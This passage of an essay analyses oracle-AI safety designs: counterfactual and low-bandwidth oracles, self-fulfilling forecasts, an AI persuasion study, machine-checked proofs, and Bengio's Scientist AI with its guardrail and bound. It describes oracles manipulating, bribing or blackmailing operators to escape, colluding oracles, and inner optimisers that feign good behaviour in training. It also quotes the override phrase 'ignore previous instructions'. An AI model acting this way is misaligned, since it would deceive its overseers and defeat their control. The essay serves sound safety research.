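where A measures the answer's accuracy, U measures how far its likely effects would advance some goal, and ε is a very small positive number. If both A and U range from 0 to 1 and ε is a billionth, the model would never give up a tenth of a point of accuracy to advance the goal, since the most it could gain is a billionth. This is real protection against crude lies. Thorstad's point about the bank applies here too, because having a goal does not mean being willing to sacrifice everything else for it.

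But there are often many equally accurate ways to answer a question in prose. Suppose an official asks the model to summarise its record as a forecaster so that her department can decide whether to keep using it. One summary could begin with the storms the model predicted and another with the storms it missed, with the same correct figures in both. If the two score equally for accuracy, even a preference with an ε of a billionth decides which one she reads. The same preference could affect every answer that has several equally accurate versions, and a widely used model might give millions of answers a day.

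Tests of accuracy would not detect this, because the model never sacrifices accuracy. Investigators could compare thousands of its answers to see whether the wording consistently favoured some outcome, but they would have to guess which outcome to look for. The developers' intentions would not rule out the problem either, since training can produce an inner optimiser, a process inside the model that pursues a goal nobody specified. *Control Inversion* cites evidence that increasingly capable AI systems already show strategic deception and resistance to shutdown.

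## Superhuman oracles that only answer questions

An oracle can act only by answering questions, but it may have any goal at all. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied this problem in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). A sealed oracle that could pursue its goal better outside has a reason to choose answers for their effect on readers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that it could, for example, pretend to be benevolent, bribe or blackmail its operators, or give answers that subtly change the world until somebody releases it.

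The earliest evidence comes from informal role-play experiments, including one that Yudkowsky ran in 2002. One person played the oracle and tried to persuade another, who played the supervisor, to let it out. Armstrong and O'Rourke report that the oracles succeeded surprisingly often. This is weak evidence about how a trained operator would behave, because the supervisors had nothing real to lose. But the oracles were also played by humans, and a superhuman oracle might be more persuasive.

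Yampolskiy thinks that limiting a superintelligence to answering questions will not keep it under control. In *Despite Doomsday Warnings*, a 2023 magazine interview, he argues that such a machine could slip extra information into its answers and use it to manipulate its operators, and that a completely sealed machine would be useless. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he had already described confinement, off switches and tripwires as temporary measures at best.

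An oracle's answers can be restricted without silencing it, however. As Alfonseca and colleagues mention, Yampolskiy himself suggested in 2012 that a confined AI might answer only yes or no. Such answers would still be useful, for example to an engineer asking whether a bridge will hold, and it would be hard for the AI to bribe anyone with them. Yampolskiy's objection also assumes that the machine wants to manipulate its operators, which an oracle without goals would not.

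An oracle whose only goal is to be accurate might seem to have no reason to manipulate anyone either.

### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is below 30 per cent, depositors stay calm and the true chance of a run is 10 per cent. If it is 30 per cent or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance rises to 99 per cent. Forecasts of 10 per cent and 99 per cent would therefore both be accurate, but only because the newspaper published them. The second is a self-fulfilling prediction.

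Suppose also that the developers reward the oracle for having a small squared error, a standard way to score forecasts. If the forecast is p and the true chance is q, the expected error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which equals q(1 − q) when the forecast is accurate. For the two accurate forecasts, this gives

0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.

The oracle does about nine times better by causing the run, even though it tells no lies and has no preference about what happens to banks. A nearly certain event is easier to forecast than an uncertain one, so an oracle that can choose between them will choose the nearly certain one. If a calm forecast had left only a 0.5 per cent chance of a run, the same oracle would have given that forecast instead.

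This oracle is an agent by the definition used here. Its developers gave it a goal that seems to be only about its answers, but its score depends on what happens at the bank, which the oracle can influence.

The incentive can also make an oracle inaccurate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the chance of a bank run rises smoothly with the forecast, and the accurate forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. With squared error, 10 and 90 per cent each have an expected error of 0.09, and 60 per cent does much worse. A forecast of 100 per cent is an exaggeration, because it raises the true chance to only 94.6 per cent, but its expected error is just 0.054. It scores best because it makes the outcome more certain, which lowers the expected error by more than the exaggeration raises it.

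This usually happens when a forecast has a smooth influence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, an accurate forecast between 0 and 100 per cent almost never has the best expected score. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each. The best-scoring forecasts were off by an average distance of 0.1, treating each set of five probabilities as a point in space.

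A better scoring rule can help a little. For yes-or-no questions with a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome, some rules can keep the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to accurate. But these rules must penalise errors at some probabilities enormously more than equal errors at others, and they still favour one of the most extreme accurate forecasts. For three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but only for yes-or-no predictions in a model that includes audits.

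Developers could instead try to train a predictor that has no preferences about outcomes, as Bengio and colleagues propose. Armstrong accepted that an oracle would pursue reward, and proposed designing the reward so that the oracle doesn't earn any by influencing people.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke start from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises its reward. Escaping would give it the highest possible reward, and at least one of its possible answers would lead to its escape.

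Their counterfactual oracle gives its answer before a random event determines whether anybody will read it. Usually, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero and only then read the answer. Occasionally the answer is erased before anyone sees it. An automatic system then waits for the outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and gives the oracle its reward. If F is the quantity in question, *o* the answer and S the scoring rule, the reward is

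R = I × S(F, *o*),

where I is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise.

The oracle can get a reward only if nobody reads its answer, and an unread answer can't influence the outcome. Its best strategy is therefore to report what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer. The oracle gets nothing for persuading a reader to release it, because by then it is off and its reward is already zero. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram of the actual world beside the imagined one. No path in the diagram leads from the actual world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change the actual world.

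If 1 per cent of answers are erased before anyone reads them, about 100 out of 10,000 questions supply all the oracle's reward, and people can read the other 9,900 answers. If a bank would have a 10 per cent chance of a run when nobody sees a forecast, the oracle forecasts 10 per cent, and the depositors stay calm.

In other cases the answer stops being accurate once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, whose actual profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the published forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to forecast 6, but publishing this raised the profit to

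0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

The network's error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for published ones. An oracle scored on published forecasts could have improved its score by forecasting 10.5, which would have come true. The counterfactual oracle doesn't inflate its forecast, but investors need to remember that the forecast describes a world in which they never saw it.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a forecast of a future risk should ideally turn out wrong because people acted on it. If a health ministry learns that 40,000 people will catch measles unless somebody acts, it can start vaccinating to prevent many of those cases.

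The counterfactual oracle can't answer every question. The automatic system must determine the right answer without human help, so people can't usefully ask which of two novels is better. To ask whether a treatment works, they must be prepared to run the trial even when the answer has been erased. They also have to do without any erased answer, because if they asked a second oracle the same question, the first could predict this and would forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. A ministry that erased 1 per cent of its answers would therefore sometimes face an outbreak without a forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* tries to avoid this problem with a design that erases answers only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. The operators then lose no answers, but they depend on an accurate model of that world.

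A more serious limitation is that the design assumes the oracle cares only about its reward. An oracle with a goal of its own could pursue it through the answers people read. Suppose it again weighs accuracy, A, against a weak preference about the world, εU. Since it is rewarded with probability 0.01 and read with probability 0.99, it maximises

0.01A + 0.99εU,

which gives the same ranking of answers as A + 99εU. Rare erasure therefore makes a stray goal count 99 times as much relative to accuracy. If ε was a billionth, it would still count for very little. But if the operators erased fewer answers in order to lose fewer, the goal would count for more.

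The erased answers provide a random sample for checking the rest, because the oracle can't predict which ones will be erased. If 5 per cent of its answers were wrong, a sample of 100 would include at least one error about 99.4 per cent of the time. But if the oracle gave a deliberately harmful answer once in 10,000 questions, a sample of that size would miss it 99 per cent of the time.

### Choosing from a fixed list

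Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle restricts the answers themselves. People write a list of answers that they are confident are safe, and the oracle can only pick one. If a chemist lists 1,024 compounds and asks which to test first, the answer carries

log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits

of information. That may save her years of work, but it is far too little for a threat or an argument.

This protection depends much less on the oracle's aims. If every entry on the list is safe to follow, even a hostile oracle can't cause a disaster with one answer. It could still deliberately name the least promising compound and waste some of the chemist's time. But the people who wrote the list may have missed a danger. If one of the 1,024 compounds becomes a nerve agent when heated, a hostile oracle could choose that one.

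The oracle's aims matter more when people ask many questions. Ten thousand answers of 10 bits each carry 100,000 bits, enough for 12,500 characters of plain text, or several pages of argument. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the oracle to pursue only the reward for its next answer. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) suggests resetting an oracle after each question to prevent it from manipulating users over a long period. But an oracle can keep its goal after losing its memory, so identical copies might still follow the same plan.

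Using several oracles causes a similar problem. Suppose people believe that any 5-bit message is safe, but they need a 10-bit answer. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If they can check the first half and reward that oracle before starting the second, this is safe under Armstrong and O'Rourke's assumptions. If they can only check both halves together, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, since both would gain from an escape.

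Limiting an oracle to a one-bit answer does not prevent self-fulfilling predictions either. Suppose the newspaper asks only whether there will be a run on the bank, and depositors treat a "yes" like any forecast above 30 per cent. "No" would be right 90 per cent of the time and "yes" 99 per cent of the time, so an oracle rewarded for being right answers "yes", and that answer is enough to cause a run.

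People should therefore ask a low-bandwidth oracle only questions whose best answer stays the same after they hear it. The question about the bank fails this test because the best answer is "no" if the oracle stays silent but "yes" if it answers. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

The low-bandwidth oracle can help with some questions that the counterfactual oracle can't answer, because people read its answers and judge the results themselves. For example, a foundation choosing which research project to support can fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The foundation doesn't have to define "better" in advance. But the oracle's reward then depends on human approval, so it might favour a project that will impress the judges over one that will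 succeed.

Armstrong and O'Rourke think both designs could work even for a superintelligence, as long as each task is separate and people take the necessary precautions. This seems right on their assumptions. The counterfactual oracle can write answers of any length, but only its interest in the reward prevents it from misusing them. The low-bandwidth oracle's safety depends less on its motives, but it can't explain an idea that nobody put on its list of possible answers.

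### How persuasive text can be

Most people who consult a superhuman oracle would probably want explanations in ordinary prose, which would give the oracle much more scope to influence them. How much more depends partly on how persuasive an AI can be with text alone. The best evidence so far comes from four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

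In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a human or an AI model that argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about a neutral topic. The people with the best records as persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also helped choose the proposals and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them.

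| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over the debaters had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points. Forty-three of the debaters then had eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. Afterwards, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

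In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This gives some support to Armstrong and O'Rourke's idea of limiting bandwidth, but the restricted AI was still as persuasive as the best humans in the study. A stricter limit, such as only letting an oracle choose from a list of compounds, would leave it no room to make an argument.

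When the researchers followed up after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers on donations. This fading is less reassuring in the case of an oracle that wants to escape, since it needs to persuade an operator only once, and only for long enough to open the box.

The experiments show that existing models are good persuaders, which makes it more plausible that a superhuman oracle with a goal could manipulate its readers. But the participants had volunteered for online surveys and stood to lose at most £1, and moving a stranger's opinion about a policy by 13 points is very different from getting a wary engineer to break a safety rule. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how often an oracle would succeed against people who expected it to try to manipulate them.

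They also provide little evidence about whether an oracle without aims would try to persuade anyone, because Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to persuade. Such an oracle could still change many minds by accident. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and a thorough answer to a hard question contains many claims. Participants were also very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

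An honest oracle's mistakes could be as convincing as its correct answers. Random mistakes would mislead readers in different directions, and some would cancel out. But if the training data contained a consistent bias, the oracle could mislead millions of readers in the same direction, even if it had no goals.

### Answers that people can check

People can check some answers, such as the factors of a large number or a mathematical proof, whatever the oracle's motives. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had each been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that the company published a 249-page manuscript and versions of all ten proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. None of the Lean proofs contains "sorry", the word used to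 mark a missing step.

According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people helped write the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, but AI generated the mathematical arguments. A mathematician who distrusts both OpenAI and its model can run Lean's proof checker herself. She still has to make sure that the formal statement means what she thinks it means, since a flawless proof of the wrong theorem would also pass. But a statement is usually much shorter than its proof, and she understands the subject.

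Machine checking can also turn a long answer into a short one. If people only want to know whether a theorem is true, they can send the oracle's proof straight to the checker without reading it, and the checker reports "valid" or "invalid". They would then never see any attempt at persuasion hidden in the 249 pages, provided that the proof can't exploit a bug in the checker. People could use an oracle this way without trusting it at all, although mathematicians usually want to understand why a theorem is true, and they would have to read the proof to do that.

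Earlier in the year, OpenAI had run into the difficulty of checking proofs without such a program. The company's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at ten research problems and acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. A reviewer has to follow each argument in prose and notice what is missing. If the model that wrote the proof is better at mathematics than the reviewer, an error may be very hard to find, and if the model is also trying to deceive, it can put the error where the reviewer is least likely to look.

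Outside mathematics, checking an answer usually takes longer and is less conclusive. A laboratory can test whether a compound kills a bacterium, but finding out whether the drug damages patients' livers may require a trial lasting years. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* warns that even an oracle limited to one field might give answers that are hard to verify and use them to carry out a plan its user knows nothing about.

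Chess offers a low-stakes way to study this problem. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) propose giving a player advice from a chess program that is far better than she is but that she can't fully trust. She has to decide whether to follow a move whose purpose she may not understand. If players did best by always ignoring the advice, that would be a bad sign for the safe use of a powerful general oracle. If they learned to benefit from it, that would be encouraging, but a chess player finds out within hours whether she won. An official who follows an oracle's advice about the economy may never find out whether it was good, and could easily get into the habit of following it without review.

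## Predictors trained to have no stake in outcomes

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would rather train a system that has no goals than try to make an oracle's reward harmless to pursue, as Armstrong and O'Rorke did. He and his colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in February 2025. That June he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues added a formal argument that training is unlikely to make such a system dangerous.

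The central part of the design is a Predictor, which takes a question and some context and returns a probability. For example, a doctor might enter a patient's test results, ask how likely a drug is to damage her liver, and get the answer "4 per cent". The Predictor would cover every subject, unlike a weather model, so a good enough one could outperform people at any task that consists of judging what is true or likely.

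### Knowledge without goals

Superior knowledge doesn't logically require goals. Given a set of starting beliefs, called a prior, and a body of evidence, Bayes' rule determines the probability of every statement. These probabilities, written P_n when the evidence consists of n records, reflect all the evidence, including evidence about people who lie and scheme. But they are only numbers, and nobody chose them for their effect on a reader. Nobody can compute P_n exactly for questions about the real world, so a predictor without goals is possible in practice only if training can approximate P_n without introducing goals.

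Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, compares current AI training to training an actor, who learns to imitate and please people. He would rather train AI to be like a psychologist, who studies the same people to explain their behavior and can predict that a patient will lie without lying herself.

A Predictor of this kind can know as much as a language model. Bengio and colleagues point out that one could ask it how likely each possible next word is in any unfinished text. Its answers would reproduce what a language model computes, so a Predictor that answered correctly would have to contain the same knowledge. They treat matching that knowledge as a requirement for engineers and have not tested whether current training methods achieve it. Still, the argument counters the suspicion that only a system with goals could know so much.

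### Recording claims as claims

A language model trained on ordinary text learns to write what people write, including flattery, threats and pleas for survival. Bengio and colleagues would therefore rewrite the text before training, a step they call epistemic contextualisation. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, give the example of a company that calls its product safe. The rewritten text would record that Company X made this statement on a particular date, which is true whether or not the product is safe.

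In his talk, Bengio gives the example of a job candidate who says "I agree with you" in an interview. A model trained to continue such conversations learns to say agreeable things. A Predictor would learn only that the candidate said it, and would have to estimate whether she meant it or just wanted the job.

The developers would record something as a fact only if it was a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proved statement. They would record everything else as a claim, with its source and date. The Predictor could then learn from the Flat Earth Society's website without accepting its claims, because they would be recorded only as claims the society made, and nearly all the other data would count against them.

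Bengio and colleagues specify what this step must achieve but give no complete algorithm for it. Some cases are hard to sort, such as a hospital note that a patient's temperature was 39 degrees, which could be a measurement or a nurse's claim about one. The developers would presumably need another AI model to sort trillions of words, and any claim it mistook for a measurement would enter the data as a fact. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare, and want the finished system to allow for them by answering more cautiously when safety is at stake.

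### Estimating what is true

Predicting who claimed what is of little use unless the Predictor can also estimate whether the claims are true. So whenever a record states that somebody claimed X, the system must include "X is true" among the statements it uses to explain the record. A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes other statements that might help explain it, and the Predictor estimates how probable each one is. For a hard question, the system can sample several such explanations and average the results, just as a mathematician may become surer of a conjecture after sketching a proof.

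Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of products like Company X's are safe. Makers of safe products say so 95 per cent of the time, and makers of unsafe ones 70 per cent of the time. After the company's statement, an ideal Predictor would put the probability that the product is safe at

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 67 per cent.

The statement changes the estimate only a little, because companies with unsafe products usually say the same thing. If the product then fails a laboratory test that fails 10 per cent of safe products and 80 per cent of unsafe ones, the probability that it is safe drops to about 20 per cent.

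This calculation depends on "the product is safe" meaning the same thing in the Predictor's model of the world as it does to users. Training could instead give the phrase a similar meaning, such as "experts call the product safe". Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor will usually learn the intended meaning, because a single fact can explain many measurements, translations and claims. They present this as an assumption that developers should test.

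It seems weakest where everyone makes the same error. If the only data were the medical books of 1600, "bloodletting cures fevers" and "physicians believe that bloodletting cures fevers" would explain the text about equally well. Records of which patients died would distinguish the two explanations.

### Training without regard to consequences

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training a model to please people means training it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs. Consequence-invariant training forbids any part of the process from rewarding, penalising, ranking or selecting a candidate model because of what its answers would cause after release.

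The developers would train the Predictor on a fixed set of records, with a score that is perfect only if its probabilities equal P_n. If developers score an oracle on next month's bank runs, it can improve its score by causing one. The Predictor can't improve its score this way, because its data include nothing that happens next month. It can still learn to forecast the effects of publishing a forecast. When several forecasts would each come true if published, ordinary software with written rules chooses between them.

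Developers could easily break the rule without noticing. Suppose a company tries two versions of its Predictor on customers for a month and keeps the one whose customers made more money. The company has selected a model for its effects on the world, even though both versions learned from fixed data. Companies routinely compare products this way, so following the rule would take unusual discipline. To comply, they could use what they observed after release only as ordinary records for a later training run.

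Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically, by asking whether equivalent futures get equal treatment. In a simplified version of their example, a marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right every turn. The published forecast influences the marker, so that a forecast of 70 per cent for a step to the right makes the true chance 70 per cent. A forecaster could therefore steer it. Since the setting treats left and right alike, a consequence-invariant forecaster Q must give mirror-image forecasts at mirror-image positions:

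Q(right at position z) = 1 − Q(right at position −z).

If the predictor forecasts a 70 per cent chance of a step to the right at −3, it must forecast a 30 per cent chance at +3. To steer the marker towards +5 from both positions, it would have to forecast that a step to the right is more likely than a step to the left at both, which the rule forbids. But it could steer the marker back to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

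This limitation matters because the outcomes people fear most, such as an AI takeover, have no obvious counterpart that is equally likely and differs only in its labels. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which they leave as an open question. They also require the property only of the training process, since an imperfect Predictor may accidentally make errors that favor one outcome over another.

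### Withholding risky answers

An honest answer can still be dangerous, so ordinary software would check each one before release. The designers first describe a harmful event H in words, such as a chemical attack. The software asks the Predictor how probable H is if people get the answer and how probable it is if they don't, and computes the difference in log-odds:

Δ = ln(odds of H if released) − ln(odds of H if withheld).

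If Δ reaches a threshold α, the software withholds the answer. Suppose a recipe would raise the probability of an attack from one in a million to one in 100,000. Δ is then about ln 10 ≈ 2.3, so with a threshold of 0.1 the software would withhold the recipe, even though the attack would remain very unlikely.

Bengio wants to use the same method to check actions that other AI systems propose. In his talk he compares the Predictor to a prison guard, who must not be deceptive even if the prisoners are. Predicting that an action will hurt people requires a good understanding of the world, but no goals. But the arrangement depends heavily on the Predictor, because one that underestimates a danger will also approve its own dangerous answers.

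### A bound on dangerous Predictors

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, with the guardrail running, its answers would together raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit that the designers choose. They sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their loss, which measures how far their probabilities are from P_n overall. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. The theorem is

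P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

By definition, the dangerous fraction of each band after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed this product either. Training may move a Predictor from one band to another, but the limit is the same in every band.

Everything then depends on the size of the two factors, which nobody can compute directly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that R_shell is 10⁻⁹ and C_bad is 10³. The bound is then

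10³ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁶,

or one in a million. If C_bad were 10⁹, the product would be 1 and the bound would be empty, since no probability is greater than 1. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the probability as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. The theorem supplies no number, so this description relies on informal arguments that both factors are small.

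For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that require large or numerous errors that fit together. Their example is a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 healthy users over 100 critical replies each, it would have to approve 10,000 replies wrongly. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a band made any given error, independently of the others, the fraction that made them all would be

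(10⁻²)^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

They call the calculation illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. Independence would be very surprising in a neural network, because one systematic bias, such as underestimating harm that builds up slowly, could produce most of the 10,000 errors. If one random network in a million within some band had that bias and was dangerous because of it, R_shell would be at least 10⁻⁶.

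Bengio and colleagues also make a geometric argument. Suppose a Predictor can answer 10^12 questions and a harmful plan depends on 10,000 of them. If its errors were spread in random directions, those questions would account on average for a hundred-millionth of the total error, and would very rarely account for a much larger share. They accept that this advantage can disappear if the dangerous errors barely affect the loss, so they require the training to give real weight to questions about harm.

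For C_bad, they argue that training contains no signal about which Predictors would do harm, so it could favour dangerous ones only through accidental correlations. This is plausible but would be hard to confirm for either factor. Researchers could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one narrow band, but failing to find them would prove little. They would struggle even to collect a sample in the low-loss bands, because hardly any network with random parameters predicts well.

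The table shows how much of the wider case rests on proof.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| P_n treats equivalent futures alike | Proof |
| C_bad × R_shell limits the probability of a dangerous Predictor | Proof, if C_bad is finite |
| Both factors are small | Informal argument |
| Training brings the Predictor close to P_n | Assumption |
| Factual statements acquire their intended meaning | Assumption with informal support |
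| P_n itself would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumption, which developers must check for each use |

P_n might be unsafe even with the guardrail, because answers that are harmless individually can add up to a serious risk. If α is 0.02 and each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds by 0.01, the software releases them all. Together they could raise the log-odds by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues mention, as one remedy, a total risk budget that the answers gradually use up.

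### What the argument excludes

Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes that result from a lack of data or computing power. In 1930 chemists had no evidence that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer, so a perfect Predictor with the records of the time would have approved them as refrigerants. The theorem measures danger by P_n, not by what happens, so it would not count this Predictor as dangerous.

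They also exclude misuse, hostile inputs, the safety of agents built on the Predictor, and interactions between several Predictors. The recording step might give some protection against hostile inputs, since the sentence "ignore previous instructions" would enter the system only as something that somebody wrote. They leave this possibility to future work. Several Predictors could cause trouble even if each was safe alone. If rival banks published forecasts from their own Predictors, each forecast could change the events that the other banks were forecasting.

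The argument also assumes that nobody has tampered with the prior or the data, and that withholding an answer is the safe choice. That second assumption may fail in an emergency ward, where a patient could die because the doctor got no answer. Lu and Bengio present Scientist AI as one of several layers of protection, alongside restrictions on what a system can access, independent checks and continuous monitoring.

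### Hidden goals in an accurate Predictor

Training could still produce an inner optimiser, a process within the network that pursues a goal nobody specified. To predict a grandmaster's next move, for example, a network may have to search for good moves itself, and that search process could come to serve other goals. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described an especially worrying case, in which the inner optimiser behaves well during training so that developers don't correct it, then pursues its own goal after release.

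Bengio and colleagues reply that only P_n has zero loss, so a hidden goal must raise the loss unless it leaves every answer unchanged, in which case it does no harm. To cause a disaster, the process would have to distort many safety estimates consistently, and they argue that this is rare. The Predictor also has no memory of earlier questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

Another advantage is that the predictor answers in numbers. A tiny preference could decide between equally accurate wordings in prose, but a probability leaves almost no room for this. If P_n gives 4 per cent, any other number is less accurate. The explanations still leave some freedom, because the Explainer selects which of many relevant statements to mention.

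The reply is weaker when training stops short of zero loss, as all real training does. The loss covers every question people might ask, but developers can measure it only on a sample. An inner process that recognised training could therefore distort answers after release without raising the measured loss. Researchers at LawZero have themselves found that language models can recognise dropout, a technique used in training that randomly switches off parts of a network. They discuss whether a model could use this to tell that it is being trained.

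If training for accurate prediction tends to produce inner optimisers, C_bad could be enormous even though nobody rewards harm. For example, if one Predictor in a billion within some band was dangerous before training and one in a hundred was dangerous afterwards, C_bad would be at least 10⁷ and the bound could not be below 1 per cent. Consequence-invariant training removes the most direct cause of such an increase, but the pressure for accuracy might also cause one. Bengio and colleagues propose to look for this by comparing Predictors with similar loss. If the signals that guide training also predicted which of these Predictors behaved dangerously in tests, C_bad could be large.

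### Agents that the Predictor imagines

Christiano has raised an objection that applies even to a perfect Predictor. An ideal Bayesian reasoner considers every explanation of its data that it can express, and its prior usually gives more weight to short ones. Some short explanations describe a whole universe in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might work out that somebody is using explanations like theirs to make important forecasts. They could then make their own explanation fit all the data so far but give a misleading forecast at a critical moment. Although the beings exist only within that explanation, their choices would determine the reasoner's forecasts if it had enough weight. Researchers call a prior with this weakness malign.

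The objection is relevant to Scientist AI because Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours short descriptions and places no limit on their length. They reply that P_n can contain models of malicious agents without being one, just as a detective's theory can contain a murderer. If an explanation involving a malicious agent came to dominate, they say, developers could discover it by asking the system to explain the data. P_n would also predict the harm the agent would cause, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

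The last part of this reply fails if the imagined beings control what their hypothesis predicts, since they would make it predict that a harmful answer is safe. The bound would not help, because it measures danger by P_n, which they would have corrupted. Bengio and colleagues also require future events to follow the same causal laws as past ones. That excludes explanations in which the laws change on a certain date, but probably not ones in which the beings follow constant laws and wait for an opportunity.

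Averaging over many explanations gives better protection. Suppose the guardrail withholds any answer with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing harm. If an answer's chance of harm is 5 per cent under the ordinary explanations and zero under the malign ones, the malign ones need at least 80 per cent of the total weight for the answer to be released, because 20 per cent of 5 per cent is 1 per cent. But slightly more than 1 per cent of the weight is enough to block a harmless answer if harm is certain under the malign explanations. A small malign minority could therefore make the system much less useful, but it could get only borderline answers released. Whether malign explanations could gain more weight than that is an open theoretical question, and a real network that only approximates P_n might never represent them.

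### Whether the answers reveal what the model knows

A Predictor with no goals might still fail to report what it has learned. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. Their example is a diamond in a guarded vault. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the security camera. A model that predicts what happens in the vault may represent the theft internally. But if its trainers could judge its answers only by the camera image, it may have learned to answer as a person would after looking at the image. It would do as well as an honest model on every question the trainers could check.

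Bengio says in his talk that this problem is a challenge for anyone who wants an honest AI. A language model predicts what people would say, and people may lie or be mistaken, so even its best predictions may be false. The Predictor treats "the guard said that the diamond is there" and "the diamond is there" as separate statements. Its explanations also have to contribute to its predictions. If it predicts that a thief probably got in, and that any thief who got in took the diamond, then it would be inconsistent for it to also give a high probability that the diamond is still there, and training penalises inconsistency.

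Bengio and colleagues concede that this is only a partial solution, because a network may contain knowledge that it can't express in words. They add that their bound doesn't require a full solution, since hidden knowledge leads to disaster only through coordinated errors. This is a fair answer to the worry about deliberate deception. It helps less if the Predictor has mistakenly learned to treat "the diamond is there" as "an observer would conclude that the diamond is there". Where people can open the vault, the data would correct the error. But a superhuman Predictor would be most valuable on questions that people can't settle, and they might not notice the error there.

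### Evidence from existing models

The 2026 paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, when Bengio launched LawZero he planned to demonstrate the method using open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. He thinks scale matters because a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

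Experiments that start from an existing language model would be only indirect evidence for the formal argument, which requires developers to train the Predictor on rewritten records from the beginning. A language model has already learned to imitate people, so arguments about networks with random parameters don't apply to it.

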